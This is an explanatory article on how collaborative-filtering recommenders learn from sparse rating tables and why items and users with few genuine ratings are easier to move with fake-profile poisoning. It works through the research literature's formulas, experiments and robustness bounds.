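# Sparse data and cold-start users: why a few fake ratings can mislead a recommender system

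## How recommenders learn from a nearly empty table, and how fake ratings enter it

A recommender system is software that picks items a particular person is likely to want, such as films, products or articles, from a catalogue too large to browse. Some recommenders use descriptions of the items, such as a film's genre and cast. Others use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will like from the ratings or clicks of many users, without item descriptions. In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) judged collaborative filtering generally more accurate than description-based methods, but weaker on new products and new users.

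One of the first automated recommenders, described in *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994), was built for Usenet, the discussion boards of the early internet. Readers scored articles from 1 to 5, and the system predicted their scores for articles they had not yet read, on the assumption that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. The paper treats this as filling in a table, with people along one side and articles along the other. Many cells were empty because most readers had never looked at most articles. The system could not make predictions for an article that nobody had rated.

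### Predicting from similar users

Ekstrand, Riedl and Konstan (2011), in *Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, illustrate the idea with five users and four films, on a five-star scale:

| User | Batman Begins | Alice in Wonderland | Dumb and Dumber | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | – | 3 | 5 |
| B | – | 5 | 4 | – |
| C | 5 | 4 | 2 | – |
| D | 2 | 4 | – | 3 |
| E | 3 | 4 | 5 | – |

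Suppose the system has to guess what C would give *Equilibrium*. Nearest-neighbour prediction starts by measuring how far C agrees with each person who has rated that film. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, with the sums running over the items that both users have rated:

$$s(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i (r_{ui}-\bar r_u)(r_{vi}-\bar r_v)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_{ui}-\bar r_u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_{vi}-\bar r_v)^2}}$$

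Here $r_{ui}$ is user $u$'s rating of item $i$ and $\bar r_u$ is that user's average rating. C and A both preferred *Batman Begins* to *Dumb and Dumber*, and their similarity comes out at 0.78. C and D disagree about *Batman Begins* and *Alice in Wonderland*, and theirs is −0.51. The prediction takes C's own average and adds the neighbours' departures from their averages, weighted by similarity:

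$$\hat r_{ui}=\bar r_u+\frac{\sum_v s(u,v)\,(r_{vi}-\bar r_v)}{\sum_v |s(u,v)|}$$

A rated *Equilibrium* one star above A's average and D rated it exactly at D's average, so the prediction for C is 3.67 + 0.60, or about 4.27 stars. (Ekstrand and colleagues print 4.667, because their arithmetic uses a 2 for D's rating where their table has a 3.)

Each of those similarities rests on two films. In a large catalogue, most pairs of users have rated few of the same items, so they can look like close matches by luck. Ekstrand and colleagues describe a correction for pairs with fewer than 50 shared items, which multiplies their similarity by the number of shared items divided by 50. This would cut both figures above to a twenty-fifth of their size. GroupLens' *Similarity Functions for User-User Collaborative Filtering* recommends a different measure, cosine similarity on ratings with each user's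 average subtracted, which gives a lower score to users whose histories barely overlap. Another common variant compares columns instead of rows, so two films count as similar if the same people like and dislike them.

### Matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation learns a short list of numbers, called an embedding or vector, for every user and every item instead of comparing neighbours. If $p_u$ is the vector for user $u$ and $q_i$ the vector for item $i$, the predicted rating is their inner product, $\hat r_{ui}=q_i^\top p_u$, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Koren and colleagues mention lists of 20 to 100 numbers. One entry might turn out to track how serious or escapist a film is, although nobody specifies this in advance.

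Working systems also account for the average ratings of films and users. In an example from the same article, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above that, and Joe, a critical user, rates films 0.3 lower than other people do, so the starting guess for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.9. The vectors are then fitted only to the difference between the actual rating and this guess, written $r_{ui}$ in the formulas below.

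Training means choosing all the vectors at once to minimise

$$\sum_{(u,i)\in\mathcal K}\left(r_{ui}-q_i^\top p_u\right)^2+\lambda\left(\sum_u\|p_u\|^2+\sum_i\|q_i\|^2\right)$$

where $\mathcal K$ is the set of user-item pairs with a known rating. The first part measures how badly the model fits those ratings. The second, whose strength $\lambda$ the designer sets, penalises large numbers in the vectors. Without it a model with many free numbers and few ratings will fit the known cells closely and predict the empty ones poorly. Salako (2026), in *Latent Geometry of Taste*, measured this on MovieLens 32M, a set of about 32 million film ratings. With 100 numbers per vector and the weakest penalty in the trial, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.42 stars on the training ratings and 1.07 on ratings held back for testing. Ten numbers per vector and the strongest penalty fitted the training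 ratings less well, at 0.70, but brought the test error down to 0.78.

Choosing every vector at once is hard. With all the item vectors fixed, though, finding the best vector for one user is an ordinary least-squares problem. Setting the derivative with respect to $p_u$ to zero gives

$$p_u=\Big(\sum_{i\in I_u}q_iq_i^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i\in I_u}r_{ui}\,q_i$$

where $I_u$ is the set of items that $u$ has rated and $I$ is the identity matrix. The same steps with the user vectors fixed give each item's vector from $U_i$, the set of users who have rated it:

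$$q_i=\Big(\sum_{u\in U_i}p_up_u^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\sum_{u\in U_i}r_{ui}\,p_u$$

Alternating least squares, a standard training method, switches between the two formulas until the values stop changing much. *Fast Matrix Factorization for Online Recommendation with Implicit Feedback* (2017) gives the same derivation for clicks and similar signals. Statisticians call the solution ridge regression.

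An example with one number per vector shows how the penalty's effect depends on the amount of data. Suppose $q_i=1$ for every item a user has rated, $\lambda=1$, and the user rates each item two stars above expectation. The formula gives $p_u=2/(1+1)=1$ after one rating and $40/21$, or about 1.9, after twenty. The penalty therefore keeps $p_u$ closer to zero when the user has few ratings. This effect depends on where the penalty appears in the objective. Koren and colleagues write it inside the sum over ratings, which in effect multiplies $\lambda$ by the number of ratings behind each vector. With that version, $p_u$ is 1 in both cases, so the penalty shrinks it no more after one rating than after twenty.

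False ratings take effect through the item formula. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) gives this formula for a table that includes fake users. Fake raters enter the sum on the same terms as genuine ones, so they make up a larger share of it when genuine raters are few.

### How empty the table is

Sparsity is the share of user-item pairs with no recorded rating or click:

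$$\text{sparsity}=1-\frac{\text{ratings}}{\text{users}\times\text{items}}$$

*Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2018) applies this definition to two datasets that recur throughout research on fake ratings. MovieLens-100K comes from a film-rating website, and Amazon Instant Video holds customers' ratings of streaming titles. In MovieLens-100K, 943 users and 1,682 films make 1,586,126 possible pairs, of which 100,000 have a rating. The table below adds the much larger MovieLens 32M, with figures calculated from Salako's rounded counts.

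| Dataset | Users | Items | Ratings | Empty | Ratings per user | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 943 | 1,682 | 100,000 | 93.7% | 106 | 59 |
| Amazon Instant Video | 5,073 | 10,843 | 48,843 | 99.9% | 9.6 | 4.5 |
| MovieLens 32M | over 200,000 | over 80,000 | about 32 million | about 99.8% | about 160 | about 400 |

The percentage of empty cells is a poor guide to how much evidence there is about any one item. MovieLens 32M has a higher percentage of empty cells than MovieLens-100K, but its average film has several times as many ratings. This happens because the number of possible user-film pairs grows much faster than the number of ratings as users and films are added. Amazon Instant Video has both a high percentage of empty cells and few ratings per item.

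The average number of ratings per item can also mislead, because it hides how unevenly the ratings are spread. Suppose ten videos share 45 ratings, with 36 for one hit and one for each of the others. The average is 4.5, the same as for Amazon Instant Video, but no video has close to that many ratings. Real catalogues are skewed in the same way. In MovieLens 32M, Salako found that a small set of blockbusters collected most of the ratings while the vast majority of films had few, and that a small fraction of users supplied a disproportionate share. The many items with few interactions each are called the long tail. Fang and colleagues drew the unpopular items for their experiments from those with at most five ratings, a limit that the average title in Amazon Instant Video would meet.

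Cold-start users and items are those with few or no recorded interactions. They do not have to be new. A film can be in a catalogue for years and have only three ratings, and a long-standing customer may rarely rate anything. Resnick and colleagues noted one way an item can continue to have few ratings. If the first few ratings of an article are low, readers who would have liked it may never open it, so they never add the higher ratings that would correct the early ones.

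For a user with no ratings, both sums in the user formula are empty and the vector is zero, so recommendations depend only on the averages and every such user gets the same list of well-liked items. A few ratings help, but unreliably. Salako invented a user who had given five stars to *Toy Story*, *Toy Story 3* and *The Lion King*, computed a vector from those three ratings, and asked for recommendations with popularity weighted very low. The top recommendation was *Irreversible*, a 2002 drama notorious for its violence, followed by *Toy Story 2*, *Toy Story 4* and *Inside Out*. *Irreversible* ranked first even though Salako had already removed every film with fewer than 100 ratings.

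### What a fake profile contains

None of these methods checks who controls an account. The GroupLens system accepted ratings under pseudonyms to protect readers' privacy. Resnick and colleagues argued that raters had a reason to be honest, since dishonest ratings would worsen the predictions they received. This argument applies to readers who want good recommendations, but not to someone who creates a fake profile, which is an account used to feed false ratings into the training data.

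Adding such accounts is a poisoning attack, which older papers call shilling or profile injection. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also counts attacks on the training process as poisoning. These arise mainly in federated systems, where each user's device trains on its own data and sends back only updates to the model, so an attacker can send false updates.

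A fake profile typically gives an extreme rating to the target item, the one the attacker wants to raise or lower, and more ordinary ratings to some filler items. The fillers make the account look like a normal customer's. They also create overlap with real users' tastes, which a recommender uses to predict what one user will like from other users' ratings. In the standard set-up of Fang and colleagues, each fake profile contained ratings for the target and ten fillers.

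A seller may use fake ratings to get a product recommended more often, or a rival's less often. Fang and colleagues treat demoting an item as a special case of promoting, since promoting enough other items pushes the target off people's lists. An attacker may instead want to make recommendations worse overall, and Wang and colleagues suggest that competitors of the whole platform are often behind such attempts. Li and colleagues express these aims as formulas. For promoting or demoting, the attacker's score is the sum of predicted ratings for the chosen items, each with a positive or negative weight. For general damage, it is the total squared change in the predictions for all the empty cells. Li and colleagues also allow for a mixture, in which the attacker promotes one item while disturbing everything else as little as possible, to leave few traces.

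### Measuring an attack

Attack size is the number of fake profiles, usually given as a percentage of genuine users. Fang and colleagues tried sizes from 0.5% to 5%. One percent is about 9 accounts on MovieLens-100K and about 51 on Amazon Instant Video. All 51 rate the target item, and the average item in that dataset has 4.5 genuine ratings, so an attack that is small relative to the whole system can overwhelm the genuine ratings of a single item.

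Prediction shift is the change an attack causes in the target item's predicted rating, usually averaged over users. If an attacker adds a sixth account to the five-user table, copies C's three ratings and gives *Equilibrium* one star, the fake account's similarity to C is 0.88. C's predicted rating for the film then drops from 4.27 to 3.22, a prediction shift of −1.05. One fake account among five real ones is an attack size of 20%, far more than researchers usually allow.

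A change in an item's predicted rating doesn't always change what users see. An item that rises from two stars to three can still miss every recommendation list, while a much smaller increase can move another item into the top ten. Many experiments therefore report the hit ratio, the share of genuine users whose list of the top $N$ recommendations contains the target item. (Researchers also use this name for a measure of recommendation quality, the share of users whose list contains an item they really chose but which the experimenters held back from training.) A hit ratio can grow by a large factor partly because it started near zero. For example, with 1% fake profiles and full knowledge of the recommender, the attack that Fang and colleagues designed raised the top-ten hit ratio for rarely rated titles on Amazon Instant Video by a factor of around 580, from 0.01% of genuine users to 5.76%.

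Research on these attacks raises two separate questions. The first is why having few genuine ratings makes an item, or a person's recommendations, so easy for an outsider to manipulate. The second is whether a system can tell new and rarely active users from fake accounts, and whether it can do without those users, since an operator worried about fakes might leave them all out of training. On Amazon Instant Video, the average genuine user has 9.6 ratings, while the standard fake profile in Fang and colleagues' experiments has 11, so a minimum high enough to exclude the fakes would also exclude the average user.

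## Why items with few genuine ratings are easy to move

Suppose a site scores each film by the average of its ratings. A film has five genuine ratings that average 3 stars, and five fake accounts each give it 5. The average rises to (15 + 25)/10 = 4.0. If the film had 500 genuine ratings with the same average, the same five accounts would raise it only to 1,525/505, or about 3.02.

An attacker needs one fake rating for every genuine one to raise either film's average by a full star, which means five accounts for the first film and 500 for the second. The number of people who use the site does not affect these figures. Using the median, the usual statistical remedy for a few extreme values, would not protect the first film, because half of its ratings would be fake.

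### The same arithmetic in matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation does something close to averaging. Take the simplest case, with one number per vector and every user's number fixed at 1. The formula for an item's vector then reduces to the sum of its ratings divided by $n+\lambda$, where $n$ is the number of genuine ratings and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. If $q$ is the item's number before the attack, that sum equals $(n+\lambda)q$. After $m$ fake ratings of $y$ the new number is

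$$\hat q=\frac{(n+\lambda)q+my}{n+\lambda+m},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat q-q=\frac{m\,(y-q)}{n+\lambda+m}$$

The ratings here are differences from a starting guess, which is fixed at 3 stars for everyone. Genuine ratings that average 3 stars give $q=0$, and a fake five-star rating has $y=2$. With $\lambda=1$, five fake ratings raise the predicted rating of the film with five genuine ratings by $5\times 2/(5+1+5)$, or 0.91 stars, and that of the film with 500 by $10/506$, or 0.02 stars. The table gives the predicted rating after five fake ratings for more cases.

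| Genuine ratings (averaging 3 stars) | Plain average | Factorisation, λ = 1 | Factorisation, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 4.67 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 3.91 | 3.67 |
| 50 | 3.18 | 3.18 | 3.17 |
| 500 | 3.02 | 3.02 | 3.02 |

The penalty works like $\lambda$ extra raters who all give the starting guess as their rating, so it pulls the prediction toward that guess whether the other ratings are genuine or fake. With $\lambda=5$ and a starting guess of 3 stars, a new film that five genuine viewers all give 5 stars gets a prediction of only 4.

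How far a rating can move also depends on the factor $y-q$. A film rated 4.5 can rise by at most half a star, while one rated 2 can rise by up to three.

### Whose ratings protect an item

In this simple case all raters are interchangeable, but real raters differ in taste. Shams and Leith (2024) showed in *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* that an item's protection against fake ratings depends on which users have rated it. Their recommender groups users with similar vectors and gives everyone in a group the same predictions. The attacker tries to promote an item to one group using fake profiles whose filler ratings resemble that group's tastes.

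Let $p_t$ be the target group's vector. For the item under attack, let $A=\sum_u p_up_u^\top+\lambda I$, where the sum runs over the item's genuine raters. This is the matrix that the item formula inverts. Let the columns of $X$ be the fake users' vectors, and let $y$ now be the list of their ratings. Fake users add $XX^\top$ to the matrix and $Xy$ to the sum that it multiplies. The Woodbury identity, a standard rule for updating an inverse, then gives the first theorem of Shams and Leith:

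$$\hat q-q=A^{-1}X\left(I+X^\top A^{-1}X\right)^{-1}\left(y-X^\top q\right)$$

The last bracket is the gap between the fake ratings and what the model already predicts for those accounts. If the gap is zero, the item does not move. For a given gap, how far the item moves depends on $A^{-1}$.

The formula becomes easier to read if all $m$ fake users have exactly the target group's vector and give the same rating $y$, which is the case that Shams and Leith analyse. The item's predicted rating for the target group then rises by

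$$p_t^\top(\hat q-q)=\frac{m\,(y-p_t^\top q)}{1/s+m},\qquad s=p_t^\top A^{-1}p_t$$

This is the one-number formula with $1/s$ in place of $n+\lambda$, so $1/s$ measures the amount of genuine evidence that limits the attacker's influence on this group's predictions.

Genuine ratings increase $1/s$ by shrinking the inverse matrix. A new genuine rater with vector $p$ adds $pp^\top$ to $A$, and the inverse becomes

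$$(A+pp^\top)^{-1}=A^{-1}-\frac{A^{-1}pp^\top A^{-1}}{1+p^\top A^{-1}p}$$

The second term never raises $s$, and how much it lowers $s$, if at all, depends on the rater. If the rater belongs to the target group, so that $p=p_t$, then $s$ becomes $s/(1+s)$ and $1/s$ grows by exactly 1. Each such rating therefore adds one unit of protection, as in the plain average. The second theorem of Shams and Leith follows, because as the number of ratings from the target group grows without limit, $A^{-1}p_t$ shrinks to zero and a fixed number of fake users lose their effect. Ratings from another group do not guarantee this.

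Genuine ratings from another group may do little to protect the target group, as an example with two numbers per vector shows. Let $\lambda=1$ and $p_t=(1,0)$, and suppose that five fake ratings are two stars above the current prediction. With no genuine ratings, $1/s=1$ and the attack raises the prediction by 1.67 stars. Suppose the item then receives 500 genuine ratings from a group with the vector $(0.6,0.8)$, whose tastes partly overlap with the target group's. $1/s$ rises only to 1.56, and the same attack still raises the prediction by 1.52 stars. The 500 ratings protect the target group about as well as half a rating of its own would. If they had come from the target group, the attack would have raised the prediction by 0.02 stars.

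However, outside ratings can still help. If 500 more ratings come from a third group with the vector $(0.6,-0.8)$, $1/s$ rises to 361 and the attack gains less than 0.03 stars. Neither outside group closely resembles the target group, but together their ratings constrain both of the item's numbers. An item with a varied audience can therefore be well protected even for a group that has never rated it. The exposed items are those with few ratings and those whose many ratings all come from people with similar tastes.

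### Tests on films and books

Shams and Leith tested these results on MovieLens-100K and on part of Goodreads, a book-rating site. From Goodreads they took the 1,000 most active users and the 1,682 books those users had rated most often. To control who rated the target item, they generated artificial users. They divided the real users into four taste groups, measured the distribution of each group's ratings for each item, and drew the artificial users' ratings from those distributions, normally with 250 users per group. They then added 100 fake five-star ratings to the target item, which had an average of 3 stars or less, and recalculated the item vectors once with the user vectors fixed. They averaged the results over 50 generated datasets. They report the rise in the predicted rating as a share of the largest possible rise, so a value of 1 means the prediction reached 5 stars.

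All the genuine ratings in the first experiment came from the target group, and their number ranged from 5 to 250, or 0.05 to 2.5 per fake rating. With 100 or fewer, the attack moved the prediction at least halfway to 5 stars, bringing it to 4 or more. With 175 or 250, it moved the prediction less than 0.4 of the way, leaving it under 4. On MovieLens-1M, a larger set of film ratings, this fraction fell from about 0.9 at the lowest ratio of genuine to fake ratings to about 0.3 at the highest. If we ignore the penalty, the formula with $1/s$ gives similar values of 100/105, or 0.95, and 100/350, or 0.29.

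In the second experiment, the target group had not rated the item, and each of the other three groups supplied between 5 and 250 ratings. Even with 250 ratings from each group, or 750 genuine ratings to 100 fake ones, the attack moved the predicted rating more than 0.95 of the way to 5 stars. Three groups were evidently too few to determine the ten numbers in the item's vector.

The third experiment again used 5 genuine ratings and 100 fake ones, but enlarged the target group from 250 users to 1,000. None of the added users rated the item, and the attack's effect hardly changed. Only an item's raters appear in $A$, so a film with five genuine ratings is as easy to move on a huge site as on a small one, if the number of fake accounts is the same.

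These conditions favoured the attacker. One hundred fake users among 1,000 genuine ones is an attack size of 10%, twice the largest that Fang and colleagues tried. The attacker also knew each group's average rating for every item. The experiment used a single update, whereas in normal training a change to the item would alter the user vectors, which would then alter the item again. Shams and Leith found the same pattern on MovieLens-100K when they ran the usual alternating updates until they converged.

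They also tried the reverse, fixing the item vectors and updating only the user vectors. The attack covered less than 0.3 of the distance to 5 stars, even with twice as many fake users as genuine ones in the target group. A genuine user's vector depends on that user's ratings and the vectors of the items rated, and a fake profile changes neither when the item vectors are fixed. So the group's average moves only because fake users have joined it.

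When the item vector moves, the change applies to all users. The attacks on one group also raised the item's predicted rating in the other three, because the groups' vectors were similar. Shams and Leith suggest that operators could look for sudden jumps in item vectors as a sign of fraud, but in their simulation a new item's vector kept shifting under honest ratings until it had about 100 of them.

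### An early experiment with nearest neighbours

Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, asked whether unpopular items are easier to manipulate when the recommender uses nearest neighbours. They used about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 MovieLens users. Their 22 target films ranged from one with no ratings to one with 2,654. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users, who gave the targets 5 stars. In the more effective version of the attack, the fake users also gave every other film a rating near its average.

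Lam and Riedl counted how many of the 22 target films appeared in each user's top 40 recommendations, because the median search for recommendations on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films. When the system predicted from similar users, 100 fake users raised the average count from 0.57 to about 11.5 per person, which they describe as a nineteen-fold increase. When it predicted from similar items, the count started at 0.24 and stayed below one even after the strongest attack.

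With similar users, a film's popularity was closely related to the increase in its top-40 appearances ($r^2=0.874$, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). Lam and Riedl concluded that new and obscure items are especially easy to promote, and advised operators to get ratings for them from trusted sources.

The correlation is weaker evidence for dilution than it looks. Eleven of the 22 films had fewer than 100 ratings and four had more than 1,000, so the result depends heavily on those four. A popular film that is already on many lists also has fewer new lists to join. And popularity did not correlate well with the change in the predicted rating, which dilution should affect most directly. This may be because the system averaged only the ratings of the 20 most similar users who had rated a film. If most of those 20 are fake, the number of other people who rated the film makes little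 difference. But Lam and Riedl repeated some runs with 500 neighbours, found only small differences, and judged the larger neighbourhood slightly easier to attack.

The fake users were also unusual in rating every film in the catalogue. They therefore shared as many films as possible with every other user, which mattered because the system applied the correction to pairs with fewer than 50 shared films. Lam and Riedl point out that an operator could easily spot accounts with so many ratings. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have to rate fewer films, which would reduce the overlap and probably the effect.

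When the recommender made predictions from similar items, the researchers found no correlation between an item's popularity and the increase in its top-40 appearances. This method estimates a person's rating of the target film from that person's own ratings of similar films, which helps explain why it resisted the attacks better overall. Fake users can change which films count as similar to the target, but their five-star ratings are not included in the average.

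### From a higher rating to a place on the list

Rarely rated items tend to start far from the top of users' recommendation lists, which works against the attacker. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested the same attack on items that had fewer than five ratings and were almost never recommended, and on items that already appeared in the top 20 for more than a tenth of users. The table gives the average top-20 hit ratios for ten targets of each kind, before and after an attack with 1% fake users on a system that predicts from similar users.

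| Dataset | Rarely rated targets | Often recommended targets |
|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust (film ratings) | 0.01% → 8.27% | 39.97% → 48.04% |
| MovieLens-100K | 0.00% → 0.40% | 24.72% → 29.70% |
| Amazon video | 0.04% → 12.09% | 18.97% → 30.90% |

On FilmTrust, the hit ratio of rarely rated items grew more than 800-fold and that of often recommended items grew by a fifth, but both gained about 8 percentage points. On the Amazon data, both gained about 12 points. On MovieLens, the often recommended films gained 5 points and the rarely rated ones gained less than half a point. In these results, whether rarely rated items are easier targets depends on whether the attacker cares about the relative increase or the number of people reached.

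By contrast, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* that unpopular items are harder to promote. They trained recommenders on MovieLens-1M, treating each rating as a simple yes, and added 1% fake users. In one of their attacks on a matrix factorisation model, the top-20 hit ratio of targets from the most popular fifth of films rose from 8.7% to 14.2%. For targets from the other four-fifths, it more than doubled, but only from 0.26% to 0.62%. They suggest that unpopular items are harder to promote because their vectors lie further from those of real users.

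The difference between stars and clicks probably contributes to this. A model of star ratings treats a film that nobody has rated as unknown. Models trained on clicks often treat a missing click as weak evidence that the person is not interested, so everyone who has ignored an item pulls its score down. Suppose there are 6,000 users, a missing click counts one-hundredth as much as a click, and each vector again has one number, with every user at 1 and $\lambda=1$. An item with 5 clicks scores 5/(5 + 60 + 1), or about 0.08, and sixty fake clicks raise it to 0.52. An item with 500 clicks starts at 0.90 and rises to 0.91 under the same attack. The rarely clicked item moves much more but still ranks well below the popular one. In such a model, users who ignore an item dilute the fake clicks on it, whereas Shams and Leith found no such dilution for star ratings.

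Site-wide popularity can also be the wrong measure. *IndirectAD* (2025) sorted target items into four bands by total clicks and tested attacks aimed at a chosen group of users. The hit ratios did not always follow the order of the bands, because an item's overall popularity can differ from its relevance to that group. Shams and Leith's second experiment led to a similar conclusion, because the ratings that mattered there were those from the target group.

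### Do sellers buy reviews mainly for new products?

Lam and Riedl studied the subject partly because a long-standing MovieLens member was convinced that people were using false ratings to promote new films. They searched the site's data for evidence and found none. A market where sellers openly pay for ratings shows more clearly which items sellers choose to promote.

For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers offered refunds to customers who bought a product and gave it five stars. Between October 2019 and June 2020, they found about 1,500 of these products and compared them with about 200,000 competitors that appeared on the same search results pages.

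| | Products with paid reviews | Competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of reviews | 45 | 59 |
| Mean number of reviews | 183 | 451 |
| Median age | 156 days | 466 days |
| Mean star rating | 4.4 | 4.2 |

Most sellers were buying reviews for existing products. When the assistants first saw a request for reviews, only 17 of the products were in their first week on Amazon, and only 94 were in their first month. About 8% had no reviews. The products were still much newer than their competitors, and may have been less established than the table suggests. Their average ratings began to climb about two weeks before the first request the assistants found, so some sellers had probably started paying earlier, and some of the 45 reviews may have been paid for.

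Buying reviews can still be worthwhile for a product that already has dozens, although they move its average less. Ten extra five-star reviews lift an average of 4.4 to 4.8 if the product has five reviews, and to about 4.5 if it has 45. He et al. calculate that the seller of a $25 product that costs $15 to make needs only 2.4 extra sales to recover the cost of one paid review. That figure depends on the profit margin, fees and taxes. It does not account for the product's age or number of reviews, although these may affect how many extra sales a review brings.

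He and colleagues looked separately at new products, which they defined as those on sale for less than four months with at most eight reviews. Sales and review counts rose more for these products than for others. Their average weekly rating did not rise, perhaps because new products typically start with a perfect score, which can only fall as more reviews arrive. A large number of reviews may therefore have been worth more to these sellers than a higher average. The extra sales faded after the campaigns ended, as they did for older products.

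These reviewers were real customers with genuine purchase histories, and the study measured sales and search position rather than personalised recommendations, so it is better evidence of which products sellers choose to promote than of how much such reviews would shift a recommender's output. The final version of the paper, *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He et al., 2022), concludes that the practice mostly serves low-quality products. After sellers stopped paying for reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, particularly for young products.

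## When a short history makes a user easy to mislead

Other people's honest ratings protect an item. A user's own ratings protect the user in a different way, because a recommender uses them to determine whose opinions should count for that user. If the user has rated 200 films, the system has 200 chances to detect that a fake account has different tastes, but it has only three chances if the user has rated three films.

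### Similarity based on a few shared ratings

The Pearson formula is almost uninformative when two users have only one film in common. The numerator is then the product of the two users' deviations from their own average ratings, and the denominator is the absolute value of that product. The similarity is 1 if both users rated the film above their averages or both rated it below, and −1 if one rated it above and the other below. A fake account that has only one film in common with a real user can therefore get the highest possible similarity by agreeing about that film.

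Real users with unrelated tastes can also match by chance. Suppose any two of them have an even chance of agreeing about any film. Among 1,000 who have rated three of the same films as a given user, about 125 will agree with that user on all three. If they have 20 films in common instead, the chance that even one of the 1,000 agrees on all 20 is about one in a thousand.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Design Choices in Neighborhood-Based Collaborative Filtering Algorithms*, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2002) reported that neighbours matched on three to five films were often very poor guides to a user's taste. They tested significance weighting, which scales down the similarity of pairs with few shared films. Using ratings from 943 MovieLens users, they hid ten ratings per test user and tried to predict them. Scaling down pairs with fewer than 25 shared films reduced the error, and raising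 the cutoff beyond 50 made little further difference. To their surprise, a cutoff of 10 made the predictions worse. They suspected it was too low to remove the worst false matches. Even in the full MovieLens database of about 80,000 users, they found few exceptionally high correlations between people with more than 20 films in common.

Significance weighting can also weaken fake accounts. Suppose a user with a long history has a genuine neighbour with a similarity of 0.6, based on 40 shared films, and a fake neighbour with a similarity of 1, based on three. Without the correction, the fake account has 62% of the total weight in the prediction. With a cutoff of 50 shared films, the two similarities become 0.48 and 0.06, and the fake account's share drops to 11%. *Impact of Relevance Measures on the Robustness and Accuracy of Collaborative Filtering* (Sandvig, Mobasher and Burke, 2007) found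 that the correction made nearest-neighbour systems more robust to fake profiles.

This correction helps less when a user has rated only three films. No account can share more than three films with this user, so the correction multiplies every similarity by 3/50 or less. The prediction formula divides by the sum of the similarities, so a discount that applies equally to all neighbours cancels out. Accounts that share one film get less weight than those that share three, but a fake account that matches all three ratings keeps its full advantage. Herlocker and colleagues' data did not include such users, since everyone in it had at least 20 ratings.

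A fake account that rates films at random is less likely to overlap with a short history than with a long one. If it rates ten filler films chosen at random from the 1,682 in MovieLens-100K, it has a 48% chance of sharing at least one with a user who has rated 106 films, the average in that dataset. The chance is less than 2% for a user who has rated three. A short history is easy to match if the attacker knows which films are in it, so a user's exposure may depend on what the attacker knows.

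### How a user's ratings reduce the influence of fake accounts

Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, worked out how quickly a user's own ratings can limit the damage from fake ratings. In their model, a share $r$ of the accounts in the training data is fake. The recommender learns a probability distribution over complete lists of ratings, each containing the rating a person would give to every product in the catalogue. It then predicts a user's next rating from the ones they have already given.

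Let $H$ be the distribution that the recommender would learn from the honest accounts alone, and $F$ the one it would learn from the fake accounts alone. Yan and Van Roy call the recommender linear if the distribution it learns from all the accounts is always the weighted average

$$P=(1-r)H+rF$$

Kernel density estimation, for example, treats each account as an approximate description of a possible customer and starts by giving every account the same weight.

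When a user rates a product, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of the honest part of the mixture by the ratio of the rating's probability under $H$ to its probability under $F$. Suppose half of the accounts are fake, so the odds start at 1 to 1. The honest data imply an 80% chance that the user will like the next product, and the fake data imply 40%. If the user likes it, the odds double to 2 to 1, and the weight on the fake data drops from a half to a third.

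A single rating can also shift the weight the wrong way. If the user in this example dislikes the product, the odds fall to 1 to 3, because a dislike has a probability of 20% under the honest data and 60% under the fake data. But a user whose tastes follow the honest data will like such a product four times out of five, so each rating multiplies the odds by a geometric average of $2^{0.8}\times(1/3)^{0.2}$, or about 1.4. Ratings of ten such products would typically bring the odds to about 28 to 1.

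If the honest and fake data lead to the same prediction, the user's rating leaves the odds unchanged, but the fake accounts haven't distorted that prediction either. They can do damage only by making predictions differ from the honest ones, and those differences tend to reduce the fake accounts' weight.

### The bound

Yan and Van Roy turned this argument into a limit on the total damage. They measure the distortion of one prediction by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If $h(s)$ is the probability of rating $s$ according to the honest data and $p(s)$ is its probability according to all the data, the divergence is

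$$D(h\,\|\,p)=\sum_s h(s)\ln\frac{h(s)}{p(s)}$$

It is zero when the two predictions agree and positive otherwise. The distortion after $n$ ratings is the average divergence over the user's first $n$ products. The user here is an imaginary honest one, who gives each rating with the probability that the honest data imply. The proof for linear recommenders has four steps:

1. The mixture $P$ contains $H$ with weight $1-r$, so $P(x)\ge(1-r)H(x)$ for every complete list of ratings $x$. The ratio $H(x)/P(x)$ is therefore at most $1/(1-r)$.
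2. The divergence between $H$ and $P$ is the average of the logarithm of that ratio over honest users, so it is at most $\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$.
3. By the chain rule for this measure, the divergence between the complete lists equals the sum of the expected divergences for the individual products, taken in the order in which the user rates them. None of these terms is negative, so the first $n$ cannot add up to more than the total.
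4. Dividing by $n$ gives the bound:

$$\text{distortion}\le\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$$

The total distortion an attacker can cause across one user's predictions is limited to about 0.105 if 10% of the accounts are fake and 0.69 if half of them are. Because this limit applies to the total, the limit on the average distortion per prediction falls as the user's history grows. The bound does not depend on the size of the catalogue or the number of accounts. It holds even if the fake accounts coordinate and their owner knows the algorithm, every honest rating and the order in which the user will rate products.

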